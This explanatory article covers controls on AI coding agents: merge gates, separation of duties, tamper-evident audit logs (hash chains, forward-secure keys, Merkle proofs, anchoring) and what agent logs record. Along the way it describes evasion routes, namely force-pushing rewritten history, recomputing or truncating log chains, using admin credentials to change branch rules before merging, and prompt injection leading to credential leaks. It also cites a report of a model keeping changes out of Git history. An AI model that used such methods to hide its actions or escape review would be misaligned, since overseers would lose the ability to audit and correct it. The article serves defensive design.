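# Append-only audit logs and pull-request permissions as controls on AI agents

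## What the two controls are and what they are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read and edit files, run commands and call internet services over many steps, often with nobody watching. Companies control such agents partly with two methods from ordinary software practice. A pull-request permission model lets the agent propose changes to code, but someone else decides whether to adopt them before they take effect. An append-only audit log records the agent's actions so that people can later find out what happened and who allowed it. New entries can be added to the log, but nobody can change or remove old ones, or at least not without leaving signs that an auditor can find.

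### The agent, its harness and its credentials

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls in its replies and returns the results. The harness usually also saves the transcript, the record of the session. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the transcript.

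The agent usually needs a credential to act on another system. This is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof that a request comes from a particular account. Withholding a credential limits the agent more firmly than an instruction does. An agent told to stay out of the payments database may well comply, but if it has no credential for the database, it would have to bypass the access controls to get in.

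### The repository and the pull request

Programmers keep their code in a repository, a folder that holds the files together with the history of changes to them. The usual program for this is Git, and the best-known website for sharing Git repositories is GitHub. The unit of history is the commit. Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, describes it as a timestamped bundle of changes to one or more files, with a message explaining them and the name of an author. (Git takes the name on trust from whoever makes the commit.)

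A branch is a separate line of commits where a programmer or an agent can work without affecting other branches. Merging a branch brings its changes into another branch, most often the repository's default branch, which is usually named main. Many companies build the product their customers use from that default branch.

A pull request is a proposal for such a merge. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its web page contains the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests, the "diff" (a line-by-line comparison of old and new) and a box showing what still has to happen before anyone can merge. A reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and then asks for changes or approves. The approval is a record of the account, the verdict, the time and the exact version of the code it applies to.

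In a new GitHub repository, anyone with write access can normally change the main branch directly. The owners can prevent this by setting up a merge gate, which is a set of conditions that GitHub enforces on that branch, such as one approval from someone other than the author and a passing test.

A commit history can serve as an append-only audit log only on a branch that nobody can rewrite. Microsoft's *Components of the GitHub flow*, a training unit for beginners, presents commits as "a clear audit trail", which is reasonable for such a branch but not in general. Willison points out that Git has commands for rewriting history and that agents are very good at using them. He advises readers to think of the history as "a deliberately authored story" of the project.

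### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and it has the same length whether the data is one word or a thousand files. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so anyone who has recorded a file's fingerprint can check later whether the file has changed, even without a copy of the original.

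Git names each commit by such a fingerprint, and the merge gate relies on this. Each approval is tied to the fingerprint of the commit that was up for review. If the agent changes anything afterwards, the new commit has a different fingerprint, which shows that the approval was for an older version. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a merge script at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup, that sent GitHub the fingerprint of the checked commit with the merge command, to guard against additions made after the check. Logs can use fingerprints too. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next.

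A hash shows that data has not changed, but showing where the data came from takes a digital signature. The signer has a matching private and public key. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the document's hash, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of an agent's log on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signing ranks highest because an outsider can verify a signed entry without relying on the system that produced it.

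Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a statement is true. A false statement can be hashed like any other, and a signature identifies only a key, which an agent may be holding on a person's behalf.

### A rounding error, from request to merge

Suppose a company bills its customers by usage. A customer has three charges of $1.334 each, which add up to $4.002, so the invoice should be for $4.00. The billing code rounds each charge to $1.33 before adding them, so the invoice is for $3.99. An engineer asks an agent to fix the error.

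The agent follows the steps GitHub recommends to all its users: make a branch, commit changes to it, push (upload) it, open a pull request, respond to comments, and merge. The combined record of the morning might look like this.

| Time | Writer of the entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Harness | Engineer A gives the agent its task |
| 10:04 | Harness | Agent creates a branch, fix-invoice-rounding |
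| 10:09 | Harness | Agent edits one file, runs the tests on its own machine, commits version 7c1e |
| 10:10 | Harness and GitHub | Agent pushes the branch and opens a pull request |
| 10:16 | GitHub | Required tests pass on 7c1e |
| 11:05 | GitHub | Engineer B comments: does this also work for refunds? |
| 11:12 | Harness and GitHub | Agent adds a test with negative amounts and pushes version 91d0 |
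| 11:18 | GitHub | Required tests pass on 91d0 |
| 11:40 | GitHub | Engineer B's account approves 91d0 |
| 11:41 | GitHub | Engineer B's account merges 91d0 into main |

The main branch does not change until 11:41. Before then, even a serious arithmetic error by the agent would not have changed customers' invoices, which were already slightly wrong. The tests run twice because passing on commit 7c1e does not show that commit 91d0 will pass.

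If the agent were GitHub's own, Copilot, a person would by default also have to press a button before automated workflows could run on its changes, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. These workflows commonly include the tests and can have access to secrets, and a proposed change may alter the workflow itself.

Real cases are larger and faster. Manji chose a pull request close to the median in size and duration among those at Bashi AI that had an agent's marker, an update from main and an engineer's approval. It changed 922 lines in four commits. The required test passed, and a script then brought the branch up to date with main. An engineer's account approved the updated version, the test passed again on that version, and the technical lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. GitHub's record lists the accounts, the version, the test result and the time. Agents at Bashi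 AI were working through people's accounts, so the record does not show who decided to approve or merge.

### Preventing an action and answering for it

The merge gate can block or delay a change. In the billing example, it delayed the fix by an hour and a half, and Engineer B could have rejected it. The gate has no effect after the merge. Somebody can still reverse the change, but that does not recall the invoices sent in the meantime.

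An audit log records an agent's actions but does not prevent them. If an agent deletes a customer table, the log will show the deletion, but the table will still be gone. The log's purpose is to keep an action "answerable", as Nian and colleagues put it. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have, and the company has to work out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. They then suppose that the log shows the database query and the email, but omits that the agent had first tried to send a different email, that a policy check had blocked it, and that a person had approved the second attempt. From that log an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from an evasion. The refusals and approvals that a gate produces are therefore among the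 most important things for an audit log to record.

Both ideas are much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out a principle of "separation of privilege", which they credit to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham. They argue that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get past it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the command.

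Accountants call the same idea separation, or segregation, of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control rules for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) asks managers to divide the authorising, processing, recording and reviewing of a transaction, and the handling of any assets involved, among different people so that no one controls all the key parts. In the billing example, the agent processes the change, Engineer B reviews and authorises it, and GitHub does much of the recording. The American standard on separation of duties, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, also includes a rule that staff who administer access should not administer audit functions. For an agent, this would mean that no credential should have power over both the merge gate and the log.

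GitHub applies separation of duties to Copilot in a way that I think most auditors would recognise.

If a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who receives Copilot's finished work does not count, so another reviewer must approve it. In effect, GitHub treats Copilot and that person as a single party.

Audit logs have met with more skepticism. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can replace a mechanism that prevents it. They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the owner will see the damage. They thought this worked poorly for computers, because a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record of it. Hash chains and logs on separate machines address that objection. GAO gives priority to preventive controls and suggests stronger detective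 ones where prevention is not feasible. It also counts a high chance of detection as a deterrent to fraud, which makes sense for people, who can lose their jobs, but it is much less clear that this works on a language model.

### Four ways for it to go wrong

The two controls face four cases: an agent may make a mistake, be misled by text it reads, or knowingly exceed its instructions, or a harness or operator may keep a false record. The first three fit accident, deception and breach of trust, respectively.

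The merge gate works best against mistakes. For example, the agent's fix might work for charges but fail for refunds. If a test or Engineer B catches the error, it never reaches a customer. If both miss it, the faulty code goes into main with a valid approval. The log and the commit history then help an engineer find the commit, revert it and work out which invoices it affected.

Deception is harder to stop because the harm need not take the form of code. The bug report about the invoice might contain a sentence, planted by an outsider, telling any agent that reads it to add a hidden discount for one customer. That change would appear in the diff, where a reviewer might spot it. If the sentence instead tells the agent to send its credentials to a web address, the merge gate can't prevent it because there is no pull request to review. Only a limit on the agent's network access or credentials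 would. The log can help trace the cause if it goes back far enough. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent reads a web page with an embedded instruction, material from the page ends up in the agent's saved memory, and a later session retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. An auditor who had only the later session's log would see the action but not where it came from.

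"Knowingly" here means that the agent had the restriction in its context and took the forbidden step anyway, regardless of whether a language model can have intentions. A merge gate is useful against this because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It does depend on the agent's credentials. The account that Manji's agents used could administer the branch rules as well as merge, so an agent using it could change the rules and then merge. This is also when a log most needs to be append-only, since an agent that will break one rule may break another to hide it.

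The merge gate does not directly protect against false records, and an append-only log protects against them only in part. The log can expose an operator who edits an entry before the auditor arrives. But if the harness wrote a false entry in the first place, a seal over the log will show only that the entry has not changed since, as Dai and colleagues stress. They propose a second account of the run from a writer outside the harness. GitHub already supplies part of one. In the billing example, an auditor can compare the harness's entry for 10:10 with GitHub's, but the harness's entry is the only record of the tests that the agent ran on its own machine at 10:09.

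## How an append-only log makes altered entries detectable

Suppose one test failed when the agent ran the tests on its own machine at 10:09, and the harness recorded the failure. A week later, customers complain about their refunds, and somebody with access to the log changes "one test failed" to "all tests passed". A company can block such a change through storage and permissions, or it can make the change detectable, which requires cryptography.

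### Storage that refuses changes

Some hardware cannot erase what it has recorded. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give the examples of writable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder who took over the computer could not erase the printed pages. In their view, only hardware can prevent someone from deleting an entry, while cryptography can only ensure that someone else finds out about the deletion.

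Much of the storage vendors have sold as write-once is an ordinary disk behind software that rejects requests to overwrite or delete data. An insider with full privileges over that software, or with physical access to the disk, may still bypass it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, object that such appliances are secure only if they operate correctly, which an outside auditor usually has to take on trust.

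Database permissions are an easier way to get a similar effect, and they are well worth setting up. An administrator can let the harness's account insert rows but not update or delete them, so the harness can add a log entry but cannot alter it later. However, anyone who holds the administrator's credential, including an agent that finds it, can change the permission and then the log.

### The hash chain

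In a hash chain, an edited entry no longer agrees with the rest of the file. Write rᵢ for the text of entry number i, H for a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The logging program stores this hash with each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. Each hash depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it.

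Here is a log with five entries, and what an auditor's program finds after somebody has edited entry 3.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer A gives the agent its task | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) | Same |
| 2 | Agent creates a branch | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) | Same |
| 3 | Agent runs the tests: one test failed | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) | Different |
| 4 | Agent commits version 7c1e | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄) | Different |
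| 5 | Agent pushes the branch | h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ r₅) | Different |

The program starts from h₀ and recomputes each hash in order. At entry 3 it hashes "all tests passed" instead of the original text and gets a value that differs from the stored h₃. Each hash is calculated using the previous one, so the values for entries 4 and 5 differ from the stored ones too. The auditor learns that the first mismatch is at entry 3, but not what the original text was. Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with entry 4 would also cause a mismatch.

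Checking the hashes only works if everyone hashes exactly the same bytes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal requires programs to put each record into one fixed layout before hashing it, because the same data with its fields in another order would give a different hash. Each record contains the previous record's hash but not its own, so no hash covers the newest record until another one follows. Signing each record is optional, and the signing key belongs to the agent, so a signature gives little protection against an agent that rewrites its own log.

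The chain has a more basic weakness. It contains no secret. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can edit entry 3, recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅, and save a chain that checks perfectly. For a log of this size that takes far less than a second. Cutting entries from the end is even easier, because it needs no computation at all. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the file is identical to the one that existed just after the tests ran, and it contains no sign that there was ever anything more. (And an intact chain can hold false entries or lack true ones, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out.)

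### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

Copying the latest hash to a place that whoever might tamper with the log cannot reach fixes both weaknesses. Suppose the auditor received h₅ at 10:10. If someone later rewrites the chain from entry 3 onwards, the last hash will no longer match the auditor's copy. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, no entry in the file will have the hash h₅. The 32-byte hash covers the whole log, however long it is, and the auditor cannot read the entries from it.

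Engineers call this anchoring. An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the company made it, so a company that anchors once an hour leaves up to an hour of entries exposed. It also matters who controls the other place. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log inside the operator's own systems may show tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator. It lists timestamping services, public logs and shared ledgers as alternatives, each with its own assumptions about whom to trust. A timestamping service signs the hash together with the time, which proves that the hashed data existed by then. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds such a timestamp and a signature to the complete record of an agent's session.

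A simpler option is to send each log entry to a separate, trusted machine as it is created. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the problem they set out to solve does not arise if the logging machine has a constant, reliable connection to such a machine. Coding agents usually have such a connection, since the model often runs in somebody else's data centre. A company would do well to start with a copy on a separate machine and add the cryptography afterwards.

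### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey designed their solution for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank's computer only now and then. They wanted to stop a thief who broke into a wallet on Friday from altering Thursday's entries unnoticed. They published the journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

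The scheme adds a secret key to the hash chain and destroys the key immediately after use. It works like this (leaving out the encryption of the entries):

1. The logging machine starts with a secret key A₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy.
2. For entry j, the logging machine computes the chain's hash as before. It then uses the current key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for that hash, a short tag that nobody can produce without the key.
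3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and overwrites Aⱼ.

A hash function runs in only one direction. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 3 finds A₄ and can compute A₅, A₆ and so on, but cannot work back to A₃. Without A₃, the attacker cannot make a valid tag for an altered entry 3. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

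Deletion is also detectable. If an attacker removes entries 2 and 3, they cannot write replacements without A₂ and A₃, which no longer exist on the logging machine. The trusted machine will therefore detect the loss the next time the two are in contact. When the log is finished, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the final key. After that, an attacker cannot shorten the log and add a convincing new ending.

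In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998), Bellare and Yee gave formal definitions and proofs for this property, which they call forward security. One of their applications is protecting access logs from break-ins.

Under this scheme, an agent that takes over the logging machine at step 500 cannot rewrite the entries for earlier steps. It can write anything it likes from then on, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent this. The guarantee also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. When agents run on virtual machines, old keys may survive because operators often save copies of the machines, including their memory, and a copy saved at noon may contain the noon key.

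### Merkle trees and short proofs

To confirm that a long hash chain contains a particular entry, an auditor who holds the latest hash has to recompute every link from that entry to the end. For an entry in the middle of a million-entry log, that means half a million links, or 16 megabytes of data even if the log's operator sends only a 32-byte hash of each entry. Crosby and Wallach give a figure of 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their prototype, which used a tree instead of a chain, needed 3 kilobytes.

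In a Merkle tree, a program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, serves the same purpose as the latest hash in a chain.

Suppose an auditor knows the root hash of an eight-entry log and has a copy of entry 3. For an inclusion proof, the log's operator supplies three more hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get the hash for the pair 3–4. Combining that with the hash for 1–2 gives the hash for 1–4, and combining that with the hash for 5–8 gives a root hash. If it matches the one the auditor already had, the log contains entry 3 exactly as it appears in the copy. To pass off an altered entry, the operator would need two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256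 hash, which is infeasible to find in practice.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and therefore one hash to the proof. A log of one million entries needs at most 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Its proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes.

An auditor can also use a consistency proof to check that today's log is last week's log with new entries at the end. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. The operator supplies one hash, covering entries 5 to 7. The auditor joins it to the old root, hashes the result and gets the new root. Because this calculation uses the old root, the first four entries cannot have changed.

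The proof needs more hashes when the old log does not fill a complete subtree. If the log had three entries and now has seven, the operator supplies four hashes: one each for the pair 1–2, entry 3, entry 4 and entries 5 to 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all four. For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most log₂(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. An operator who has edited an old entry or removed entries from the end cannot produce a valid proof.

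Laurie and colleagues wrote the Certificate Transparency standard for websites, which use certificates to prove their identity to browsers. Authorities sometimes issue a certificate to the wrong party, so the standard has them enter certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, where a website's owner can look for certificates that should not exist. *Right to History* (2026), which reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, proposes the same kind of log for the actions an agent takes on a computer.

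The proofs are only useful if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator can freely change any entry they know nobody will check. They therefore want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting signed root to an auditor immediately, before the submitter and the operator can agree to change the entry.

### Two readers, two logs

An operator can also keep two logs, showing the company's engineers one in which a test failed and the outside auditor one in which all tests passed. Each log has its own root, and the operator can supply valid inclusion and consistency proofs for both, so neither the engineers nor the auditor will find anything wrong unless they compare their logs. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the checks in their standard don't detect it. They write that until another mechanism does, people have to treat each log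 as a trusted third party.

Most of the solution is for auditors to compare the roots they receive. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors exchange their signed roots and ask the operator for consistency proofs between them. No such proof exists for two logs that differ at entry 3. Alternatively, the operator publishes each root in a place where everyone sees the same one.

A company can also give the job to an outside witness, which stores the last root it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. If the engineers and the auditor both insist on roots signed by the witness, the operator can't show them different logs without the witness's help, and requiring several witnesses makes that help harder to get. The witness handles only hashes, so the company does not have to show it what the agents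 have been doing. The arrangement still depends on someone being honest, and Crosby and Wallach assume at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

### Git history and the force push

Git seems like it should already solve the problem for code, because every commit contains the fingerprint of the commit before it. Editing an old commit would change its fingerprint and that of every later commit. A repository's history is therefore a hash chain, or very close to one, since a merge commit has more than one predecessor.

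Git shares the weakness of a hash chain. A branch name such as main is a movable label on one commit. Suppose the branch contains commits A, B and C, and B includes a change the agent wants to hide. The agent can make a new commit B′ without that change, rebuild C on top of it as C′, and move the label from C to C′. Anyone who reads the branch after that finds A, B′ and C′, and all the fingerprints are correct.

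If the branch is on a shared server, the agent must also force push the rewritten history. With an ordinary push, Git normally moves the server's label only if the new commit descends from the old one, so the push can extend the history but not replace it. A force push drops that condition, so the server moves the label to C′, and B and C disappear from the branch. They often survive for a while, without a label on the server and in copies that other programmers downloaded earlier, which is how people usually recover from an accidental force push. Git eventually deletes commits that nothing points to. A company can set rules that refuse force pushes on a protected branch. An auditor who recorded the fingerprint of C beforehand can also see that main no longer contains it, just as with the hash h₅.

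Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of the model took steps to keep some of its changes out of a Git history.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put a hash chain, Merkle trees and outside anchoring together in one system and measured what each part adds. Their prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each of the agent's tool calls, writes a structured record of it and links the record into a hash chain. After every 100 records it builds a Merkle tree over the batch, and hashes the tree's root M together with the previous batch's result:

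Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder then publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. If an operator deletes an entire batch, the next published value will not follow from any remaining batch.

The full content of each action, which may include customer data, is encrypted and stored off the blockchain. Every event has its own encryption key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But the operator also has to keep the encrypted content safe, because if it is lost, the published value proves only that a log existed.

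Recording an event takes little time and storage. The median time was 47.6 microseconds with everything switched on, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and each event used 512 bytes, compared with 272. The paper's abstract describes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the system adds, but according to the paper's own measurements these are totals. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close the batch and sign it for publication. Most of these tests used artificial workloads, but a replay of five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, showed a similar pattern.

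Publishing more often shortens the period in which a tamperer can still alter recent entries, but it costs more. The authors measured how much computation each publication used on a test network and then applied assumed prices. For 100,000 events at one event per second, they estimated:

| Events per batch | Period exposed | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
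| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

In another test, a log of 10,000 events was tampered with at ten different positions. The hash chain alone caught every reordering, and it caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed them at the last entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash. Adding the Merkle trees caught those changes too. Only the full system, with the published values, could detect a split view, and it did so in all ten attempts.

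The simulated attacker behind these detection rates cannot have recomputed the chain after each edit, because that would have defeated the chain-only version every time. If an attacker rewrites both the chain and the trees, the published values still reveal the change, as would any other anchor out of the attacker's reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against cheaper anchors such as signed hashes or a timestamping service. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Where two organisations already agree on an auditor, they say a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper. They see the blockchain as justified when an agent from one organisation has caused harm at another and the two never agreed on who would keep the record.

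## What an agent log records, where it is captured and how long it is kept

Hashing makes changes to a log entry detectable, but it can't supply details that the entry omits. If the harness had written only "tool call, 10:10" when the agent pushed its branch, an auditor could prove that nobody had altered the entry and still not know which branch it was or who had asked for the work. Nian and colleagues hold that an auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The first four depend on what the entries contain.

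### The fields of an entry

Here is a complete entry for the push in the billing example. The harness wrote it after the push had finished.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:10:04 to 10:10:06 | When did it happen? |
| Agent | billing-agent-2, with its model and harness versions | Which agent acted, and in what version? |
| Session | 5183 | Which other entries belong to the same run? |
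| Delegator | Engineer A, task "fix invoice rounding" | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Tool call and arguments | git push origin fix-invoice-rounding | What exactly did the agent do? |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 12: agents may push to any branch except main | Did the agent have permission, and under which rule? |
| Result | Success: GitHub accepted the push | Did it work? |
| Resource and revision | Repository "billing", branch fix-invoice-rounding, commit 7c1e | What did it change? |
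| Writer | Harness | Whose account of the event is this? |
| Previous hash | h₄ | Where does the entry belong in the chain? |

The arguments matter because the name of a tool reveals little. With one more word, the same command would have been a force push.

When agents hand work to other agents, the record of who set the task is easily lost. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. Without records that link the user's request to each agent's actions, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault. The paper's sample record therefore lists everyone in the chain, starting with the user. It also includes the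 agent's permission at the time and when that permission expires, because permissions can change during a task. Sharif's proposed format is weaker here because none of its twelve required fields identifies the person who set the task.

Nian and colleagues measure the contents of a log in two ways. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that have an entry, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that those entries contain. If an agent takes 50 relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, but every entry contains only two of the eight fields an auditor needs, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

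Suppose a company lets agents change billing code only at the request of someone on the billing team. If the log entries don't record who made the request, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries there are. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside "comply" and "violate". A company would therefore do well to write down its rules first, then choose the log fields needed to check them. This works only for rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues leave open how to check a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer".

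### Changes to the agent itself

An agent's behaviour may change because somebody has installed a new model or edited its standing instructions. A log of tool calls may not show that change or who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that records both. In one of its scenarios, months after a bank introduces a mortgage assistant, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable product. The bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use and who had approved them. At many companies that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several logging systems.

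Their architecture has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs attached to the training, deployment and monitoring software send events to the log in a common format. People enter their own decisions in the same log.
- **Store.** The log is an append-only hash chain.
- **Use.** An auditor checks the chain, then filters the events by model, dataset or deployment to get a timeline.

This log records the owner, reason, scope and any conditions of each approval and each waiver (permission to skip a normal control). A company can then use a program to check that an approval precedes every deployment. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version in Python. They describe its overhead as modest but report no measurements.

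Nian and colleagues object that this log covers a model's lifecycle but leaves out an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers. A company with coding agents needs both kinds of record and a way to connect them. Sharif recommends that the first entry of each session include a hash of the agent's configuration and a list of its tools. That would connect the two records if the company also keeps the configurations themselves.

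### Five places to record an action

The same action can leave traces in several places, and none of them has the whole story.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results | What a command does once it is running; anything a faulty or dishonest harness omits |
| Tool proxy (a program between the harness and the tools) | Each call that passes through it, with the arguments, policy decision and result | Calls that take another route; most of the conversation behind a call |
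| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made, including by scripts the agent ran | The task and the reason for the action; usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Platform audit log, such as GitHub's | Requests that reached the platform, the account behind them and their effect | Work on the agent's own machine; who was using a shared account |
| Model provider | The text the harness sent to the model, and the replies, including requests for tool calls | Whether the harness carried out a call, and whether it reported the result correctly |

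Suppose the agent runs a script, cleanup.sh, that deletes a settings file. The harness and the tool proxy may record only that the agent ran the script and that the script finished without an error. The operating system's log can show the deletion, but not whether Engineer A had asked for a clean-up. GitHub has no record of this until the agent pushes something.

To combine these logs, an auditor has to know which entries concern the same action. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving each task an identifier that every request would carry and that the user's software, the agent and each outside service would copy into their records. Without that identifier, the auditor has to match entries by time and account, which gets hard when several agents share one account.

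They also want the store of records to be separate from the agent, and they want services to record the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. Sharif likewise recommends a separate recorder for all but the least trusted setups, where agents may log their own actions. He argues that a separate recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is too generous when the same company runs the agent and the recorder, since the company may well have such an incentive. (How an auditor can test one log against another is the subject of the next section.)

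Nian and colleagues tried to find out how well existing software is prepared for auditing. They used results from Agent Audit, their own program for examining source code without running it. It had scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are about security, not logging. They argue that a project with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The count of 617 findings may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and an automated check classed 615 of them as likely false positives. They report no such check for the 617, though the scanner put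 134 of those in its highest confidence tier.

### Entries written before and after the action

The sample entry for the push cannot prove that the harness checked rule 12 before pushing, because the harness wrote the entry afterwards. The harness might have pushed the branch, looked up the rule and then written "allowed".

Sharif's August 2026 revision adds a required field that records whether the entry was made before, during or after the action. A decision to refuse an action or refer it to a person must have an entry made before the action. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or passes work to another agent must also have an entry made beforehand. A second entry then records the result.

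For the push, the harness would write "allowed under rule 12" at 10:10:04 and "GitHub accepted the push" at 10:10:06. If the machine crashed at 10:10:05, the first entry would survive, and an auditor would know to look for the push on GitHub. If the harness logged only results, the log would contain no sign of the push. This works only if the harness waits until the log has stored the first entry before pushing, and doesn't push if the log is unavailable.

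An entry written before an action shows that the agent had permission, not that the action took place. Sharif's format uses "success" to mean that the agent had permission in the first entry and that the action worked in the second, so an auditor who counted successes would count most pushes twice and include some that failed. The program that writes the log also chooses the label "before", and could apply it to an entry written at 10:15, after the push. Comparing an outside timestamp on the entry with GitHub's time for the push would expose this.

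Checking and recording each call in advance takes little time, according to a second experiment by Nian and colleagues. They tested Aegis, a tool proxy that members of the team had developed. It works like this:

1. Aegis intercepts a tool call before it runs and extracts the text from the arguments.
2. It scans the text for signs of danger and applies the company's rules.
3. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
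4. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision.

Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the difference. (A call that Aegis holds for a person waits as long as the person takes.)

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The attacks were hand-picked, so this is weak evidence that Aegis would stop an attacker who had studied it. The timing result is more convincing because it depends much less on the choice of attacks. When agents delegated work, Aegis had the same problem as other systems, recording which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

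Sharif's format is not a standard. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the first version to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual in March 2026, and its status page did not list any part of the IETF as having adopted it. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is also an individual draft.

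### How long to keep the log

The European Union's AI Act has three main provisions on logs. They cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy.

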